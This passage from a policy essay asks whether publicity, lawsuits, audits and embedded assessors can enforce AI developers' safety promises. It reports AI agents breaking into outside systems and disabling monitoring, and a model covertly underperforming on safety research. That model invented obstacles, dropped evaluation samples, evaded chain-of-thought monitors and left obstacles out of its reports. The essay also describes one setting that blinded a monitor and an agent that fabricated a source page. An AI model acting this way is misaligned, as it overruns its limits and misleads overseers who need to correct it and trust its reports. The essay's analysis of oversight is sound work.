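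American states acted more directly. A coalition of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI, and Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November. He accused OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. No court has yet tested these allegations.

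Bonta also had more specific leverage. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required the company to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement gave the state a firmer basis for action than a promise OpenAI had made only in a blog post.

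### How liability can both force and discourage disclosure

During California's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 or more losses of control, which nearly four months of public attention had not revealed. The public learned the figure from the lawsuit (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state can also ask a judge to order changes, which no journalist or campaigner can do. Liability also gives disclosure force, because a company that publicly describes its tests as closely supervised may have to defend that description in court.

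The same suit gives companies a reason to publish less. Bonta supported his case with OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He could not have quoted such a report from a developer that had never looked for this behaviour.

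Suppose a company discovers that its model broke into the systems of a small business, which has not noticed. If the company discloses the break-in, it faces a 30 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $100 million, an expected loss of $30 million. If it stays silent, it faces a 10 per cent chance of being found out, and concealment raises the cost to $200 million, an expected loss of $20 million. Disclosure becomes cheaper than silence if the chance of discovery rises above 15 per cent, or if the law halves the cost for companies that report themselves. Not searching for break-ins may look cheaper than either, for the same reason that a duty to publish test results can discourage testing.

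American law already uses the second remedy for some cybersecurity information. A 2015 statute protects companies from certain liability when they share this information, which may encourage sharing, though the statute's future was unresolved in August (Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, 2026). Similar protection for AI incidents could reward a search like Anthropic's without excusing a company that ignored warnings. It would have to be narrow, or a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by disclosing it first.

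Independent investigators may face a similar problem, because the FTC also plans to request information from METR. Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that when a regulator asks an evaluator for its files, "an evaluation stops being reassurance and becomes a record". A developer that expects this may admit fewer outsiders or restrict what they can keep.

So far, the threat of liability has not stopped OpenAI from publishing bad news. It disclosed the leaked images and the disabled monitoring after several states had begun to investigate. It seems to have been less forthcoming with California, which complained in its filing that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI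 replied that it had engaged constructively and that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified. OpenAI's first long safety publication after the suit, on 18 November, mostly described its safeguards. A better test will be whether it publishes its next serious failure when nobody outside the company has noticed it.

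## When the comparison with past campaigns fails

Publicity changed conduct in some of the cases examined so far but had little effect in others. The features in this table explain much of the difference.

| Case | Could outsiders see the breach? | Who had leverage? | Cost of correction | Could the promiser withdraw? | Was the harm reversible? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo Free State | Yes, with years of effort | Britain, the United States and Belgium's parliament | High | No, but Leopold reinterpreted his promises | Only future abuse | Belgium took over and the worst abuses declined |
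| Governments criticised over rights | Often | Voters, unions and other governments | Low for most concessions, high for rulers who depend on violence | Sometimes | Prisoners could go free, but deaths were final | Modest gains, some of them brief |
| Cambodian garment factories | Yes, through inspectors | Clothing brands, the state and, until 2004, American trade officials | Low to moderate | No, because the law applied anyway | Mostly | Compliance improved, except at the worst factories |
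| Cage-free egg pledges | Partly | Shoppers, campaigners and state legislatures | Low to moderate | Yes | Only for future hens | Nearly half of American hens are cage-free, but many companies gave up |
| Software security flaws | Yes, by testing | Customers, and attackers who could use the flaw | Usually low | Most vendors had promised nothing | Only future attacks | Vendors patched about 97 per cent in time |
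| Facial analysis | Yes, by testing | Customers and competitors | Low | The companies had promised nothing | Mostly | Error rates fell sharply |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Only after a leak | Staff | Low | OpenAI had promised nothing | Yes | OpenAI dropped the threat in six days |
| AI developers' promises to pause | Partly | Staff, perhaps governments | Very high | Yes | Perhaps not | Four developers weakened or dropped them, though two paused or delayed some training in 2026 |
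| Break-ins by AI agents | Only after a victim or developer spoke up | Governments, courts and staff | High | Mostly no promise | Partly | Pauses, more monitoring and less internet access |

Quick corrections nearly always required little sacrifice, and some were made without an immediate threat of coercion. No regulator ordered Microsoft or IBM to improve their face classifiers, Project Zero's deadlines have no legal force, and several food companies went further than any state law required. But these companies gave up little, and customers, competitors or criminals who had read about the flaw, not just the publisher, could still cause harm if they did nothing. Ending Leopold's rule meant taking away a very large gain, which required governments to act. The closest exception is Anthropic's training delay, which was a significant sacrifice that no authority ordered, but publicity may not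 have caused it.

Publicity is therefore least likely to enforce AI developers' most expensive promises, which concern how they train and supervise their most capable models.

### Outsiders cannot see the breach

Morel could infer forced labour from the cargoes of ships, but an AI developer's newest model may do important work inside the company before anyone outside can test it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that help to write training code, generate training data or evaluate other models. A faulty or disloyal model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the European code asks them to describe that use. But neither specifies what information about internal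 use developers must disclose or make public, so a company could break a promise about supervising these models without any system card showing it.

Even an expert would struggle to find some of these failures from outside. In March 2026 a researcher from METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws he found. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, and the monitor then ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

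Companies can also keep quiet about what they know. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. OpenAI's officials kept the incident to themselves while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters found out anyway, so companies cannot always keep internal failures secret. Secrecy is harder when a failure affects somebody else's computers, because it has more witnesses than one that stays on the developer's own machines.

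### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some secrecy protects the public. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had mentioned the discoveries publicly on 2 December. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

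Nobody has accused the two companies of breaking a promise here, and they have a good reason to withhold the methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so vendors can't patch them. Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to move to a different kind, and the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* repeats Axios's point that governments and companies must now warn people without causing panic or helping attackers.

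The missing dates are a problem for enforcement, though. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but if one had promised to do so within seven days and had taken 60, the public could not tell. Project Zero's public list, by contrast, lets anyone check how long a vendor took. Officials know more than the public, but they also helped decide what the public would learn. An independent body could keep a dated record and publish it once most users have switched. That would not help attackers, although a broken promise revealed years later might no longer do the company much harm.

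### The developer does not know either

Fear of exposure can't make a company fix a fault it hasn't noticed. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done poor work on some safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors had not flagged this behaviour as misalignment (conduct at odds with what the developer intends).

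According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, staff began to report the problem on 20 August. One researcher had spent several days using Astra to study sabotage by AI models without progress, but made quick progress with a different model. OpenAI then built pairs of technically identical coding tasks, using names and comments to make one look like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items in the safety versions and 16 per cent in the capabilities versions.

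Reading the model's written reasoning would not have caught much. With open refusals excluded, the gap was 5 percentage points. It was still 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded every run in which the reasoning stated an intention to conceal the lack of help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded the runs in which the model had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety work, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

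A model that leaves out part of a safety evaluation can undermine public disclosure whatever its motive. In one internal case, Astra removed some samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. If a developer had promised to run a full set of tests and the model helping with them skipped some, the developer could publish a false system card in good faith, and outsiders who compared the card with the promise would find nothing wrong.

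Such failures may also become harder to find. Developers rely heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well this works on Astra, and that Google DeepMind called its newest model more challenging to monitor than earlier ones. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's next Astra model was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

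Still, OpenAI discovered the underperformance and published its findings 11 weeks after staff first noticed something wrong, having released the model in the meantime. Publicity can spread knowledge of a hidden fault only after someone finds the first example. Other developers can now run the same paired tests on their own models, much as Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement in July.

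### Rivals gain when one company holds back

Suppose a company has promised to delay a model, and breaking the promise would bring an expected loss of $2 billion. The delay costs $1 billion if its rivals delay too, and $5 billion if they press ahead. If r is the chance that the rivals delay, keeping the promise has an expected cost, in billions, of

r × 1 + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 4r

This is less than 2 only when r is above 0.75. The same bad publicity would therefore enforce the promise among companies that trust one another to wait, but not among those that don't.

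Anthropic's own record suggests that the pressure to keep up is strong. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and METR was still gathering its evidence when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would violate antitrust law.

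Governments have added to this pressure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's development. In the Congo campaign, the two main governments outside Belgium both wanted Leopold to stop, whereas the governments with the most leverage over AI developers want their own developers to win.

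A leading developer will sometimes hold back a finished model despite competition. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided not to, after tests showed that the model was worse at staying within the limits users set and less reliable in explaining what it had done (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). However, an agent that ignores its user's limits is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back as well as a safety one. It released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, and that model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

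### Customers and investors stay

Nearly two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still aiming for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Investors have reason to reward speed, because each new capability can help justify the next funding round, as Prothom Alo points out.

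Customers have had little reason to leave, because the break-ins mostly harmed outsiders. A customer who left OpenAI over them would also have found that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents. The studies of disclosure laws reached a similar conclusion about workers with no better job to go to. Both q and L in the deterrence inequality are small, even though the failure is widely known.

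Employees are more likely to act. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that people building AI believe it could "kill us all" within the decade. His resignation drew wide attention just before Amodei published his call to slow down, though Amodei gave other reasons for writing it. Amodei argues that recruits may also put pressure on rival companies, but thezvi suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices just to fit in, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. If rivals find that out, the pressure will weaken.

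Leverage over hiring also depends on researchers being scarce. If AI does more of the research, a company may lose less when researchers leave.

### Exposure may come too late

Casement's report could not help the Congolese who had already died, but the abuse had gone on for years and would have continued, so exposure could still protect others. A single disaster with an AI model might leave nothing for later exposure to correct. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this personal forecast, but the enforcement problem exists even if he is wrong about the date.

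Deterrence also weakens when the possible harm is larger than anything the company could lose. For example, a company worth $700 billion might save $1 billion by breaking a safety promise. Suppose the breach has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would destroy the company and cost the world $10 trillion. The company's expected loss is $0.7 billion, less than it saves, while the expected harm to the world is $10 billion. Even perfect publicity would not close that gap, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

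Smaller failures may give warning first, as the July break-ins did. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for publishing reports of misaligned behaviour. Engadget reports that the first batch covered six incidents. In one, an agent that needed a web page to support its answer uploaded the answer to the internet and cited that page. Regular reports of this kind could reveal hazards in AI before they cause serious harm, as reports of near misses do in other dangerous industries.

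Disclosing a model's misbehavior helps only if the developer treats the cause. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for taking a misbehaving internal model offline and writing about it frankly in July. But he warned that a company that keeps fixing individual symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb", since a more capable model may find a way around each fix. Seeing repeated fixes might then reassure the public while the danger grows.

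### Critics punish the companies that say most

The last weakness is that campaigners can discourage the disclosure they rely on. Attacking companies for broken promises and bad findings can give them a reason to promise less and investigate less. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project objected to advertisements that attacked AI companies' safety policies by quoting their leaders' own warnings about catastrophe. He wanted leaders to speak openly about the risk and feared that they would stop if campaigners used their words against them.

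Johnston suggested rewarding partial progress. When the restaurant chain Popeyes made a chicken welfare commitment, the group Mercy for Animals publicly praised it, though Johnston doubts that whoever wrote the statement thought the company had done enough. Popeyes and its competitors could see from the praise that whoever moved first would get relief from criticism. If the group had responded only with further demands, companies would have learned that concessions bring no relief.

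Some readers of the essay disagreed with Johnston. One, speaking for the campaign behind the advertisements, argued that AI companies were already behaving badly by building systems they considered dangerous, so the public ought to hear about it. Another doubted that leaders would go quiet, because silence would let others control the debate, and thought that extreme groups can make moderate demands look reasonable. Johnston replied that extreme groups may have this effect when they attack the industry, but not when they attack the modest reform itself. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had made that reform harder to win. The second reader then withdrew the objection.

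A public list of broken promises, or "wall of shame", has the same fault. Someone who tracked AI companies' commitments objected that it would discourage companies from making any that outsiders could check. If one company makes ten promises and keeps seven, and another makes none, the list would show three failures for the first and none for the second, though the first has probably done more for safety. A table showing whether each company follows each of the ten promised practices, has only promised to, or has done neither would rank the first company higher. But the same person thought even this table gave too much weight to commitments, since most were too weak or vague to mean much, and preferred to judge companies by what they do.

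Campaigns cannot easily avoid this trap. The Midas Project based its February 2026 complaint on a specific rule that OpenAI had written voluntarily. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI attracted significant scrutiny when it reported that Astra was harder to monitor. According to thezvi, OpenAI kept its frank July report off its main official account because it feared people would take it for self-promotion.

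OpenAI has nevertheless kept publishing unflattering findings, and people who think its safety work is inadequate, including thezvi, have repeatedly given it credit for doing so. The penalty for openness has therefore not yet stopped the company from disclosing. It may have a stronger effect on developers that have never disclosed, but their silence is hard to measure.

### Outside audits

Most proposed remedies aim at detection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more documents can't be enough, because many details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to examine those details privately and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust, as accountants do with a company's books. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it hasn't released.

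The report sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more confidential information and a view of the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. Several of the report's writers work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits, but they acknowledge this limit openly.

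Audits would make it more likely that someone detects a breach and that people believe the report, but they put no pressure on a company to change its conduct unless somebody acts on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that governments require audits from the AI companies they buy from, so that a bad result would put sales at risk. They also want new ways to pay auditors, because an auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to be lenient.

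An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. This requirement also reduces the disadvantage of being open, because a developer can't avoid the audit by cooperating less than its rivals.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the developer with roughly the access of an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in a few categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Outside evaluators in the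 lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

Placing outside assessors inside the developer is the best available answer to breaches that outsiders can't see, and it may also help with those the developer has missed. METR's three-week exercise found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring that the company did not know about. Assessors can also question staff and compare the answers with records. But the early trials were limited. One person did the first, and the investigators at OpenAI could not run the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The assessors would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually, if nothing else worked, to a government body.

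The permitted redactions could still hide a lot. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report on the company's pace, which came from a separate arrangement. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up in full would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also keeps details of its models' architecture from the embedded METR team. Davies and Bearman want independent experts to see such details, because a model's design can show whether it still needs to write out its reasoning.

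Unless a law requires a company to admit assessors, they depend on its goodwill. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication as one way to manage its legal and reputational risk. Such a clause would remove most of the deterrent, because a developer could leave whenever the findings were bad enough. Charnock and colleagues also recognise that a voluntary system exposes only the companies that take part. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If all six carry it out, none can gain much over the others by refusing evaluation.

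### Reports on internal use

The study of internal deployments proposes that developers report facts such as how long models work without human guidance, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make its models fool their monitors. They would report benchmark results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outside experts would see the sensitive details.

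Regular figures would reveal some broken promises. If a company had promised that experts would review every change to its training system, a report that they reviewed 60 per cent would show that it had broken the promise. But the company supplies the figure, so any faults the company hasn't noticed will be left out. Publication can also make competition worse. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a rival might speed up its work after learning that a company had moved much more computing power to internal research, which is one reason they would keep some figures private.

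### Measures that reassure rivals

Davies and Bearman address competition more directly. Most leading developers seem to want models whose reasoning people can monitor, but each may be unwilling to make sacrifices for this if the others don't. If all of them published the same measures, each could see whether its rivals were holding back too. In the example above, a company that had put the chance of its rivals delaying at 0.5 might raise it to 0.8 after seeing their figures, and the promise would then hold.

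One proposal for chain-of-thought monitoring has five indicators. Qualified outsiders would get access to the reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design. Developers would also report how readable the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, what share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much better the monitor performs when it sees the reasoning as well as the actions. Each indicator has already been reported by at least one leading developer, but no leading developer has reported all five.

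Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, so that developers can use the best available and have less opportunity to game a fixed one. This makes the figures less reassuring, because if one company reports that 5 per cent of harmful behaviour escapes its monitor and another reports 10 per cent, the difference may come entirely from the tests. A rival that distrusts the comparison has no more reason to hold back than before. This may be why Davies and Bearman also want embedded assessors or another independent body to repeat their audit.

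Rivals can also learn from shared measures that a company has stopped holding back. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway, so its competitors know that it did not treat the loss as a reason to wait. Without a way to penalize a company for a bad figure, honest reporting could speed up the decline in monitorability that it was meant to prevent.

Only legislation would directly address the competitive penalty on developers that volunteer commitments. In November Amodei proposed American laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. Such laws would remove much of the penalty by binding a developer's domestic competitors as well. They would not bind developers in China, and they would enforce the most important promises through coercion instead of publicity.
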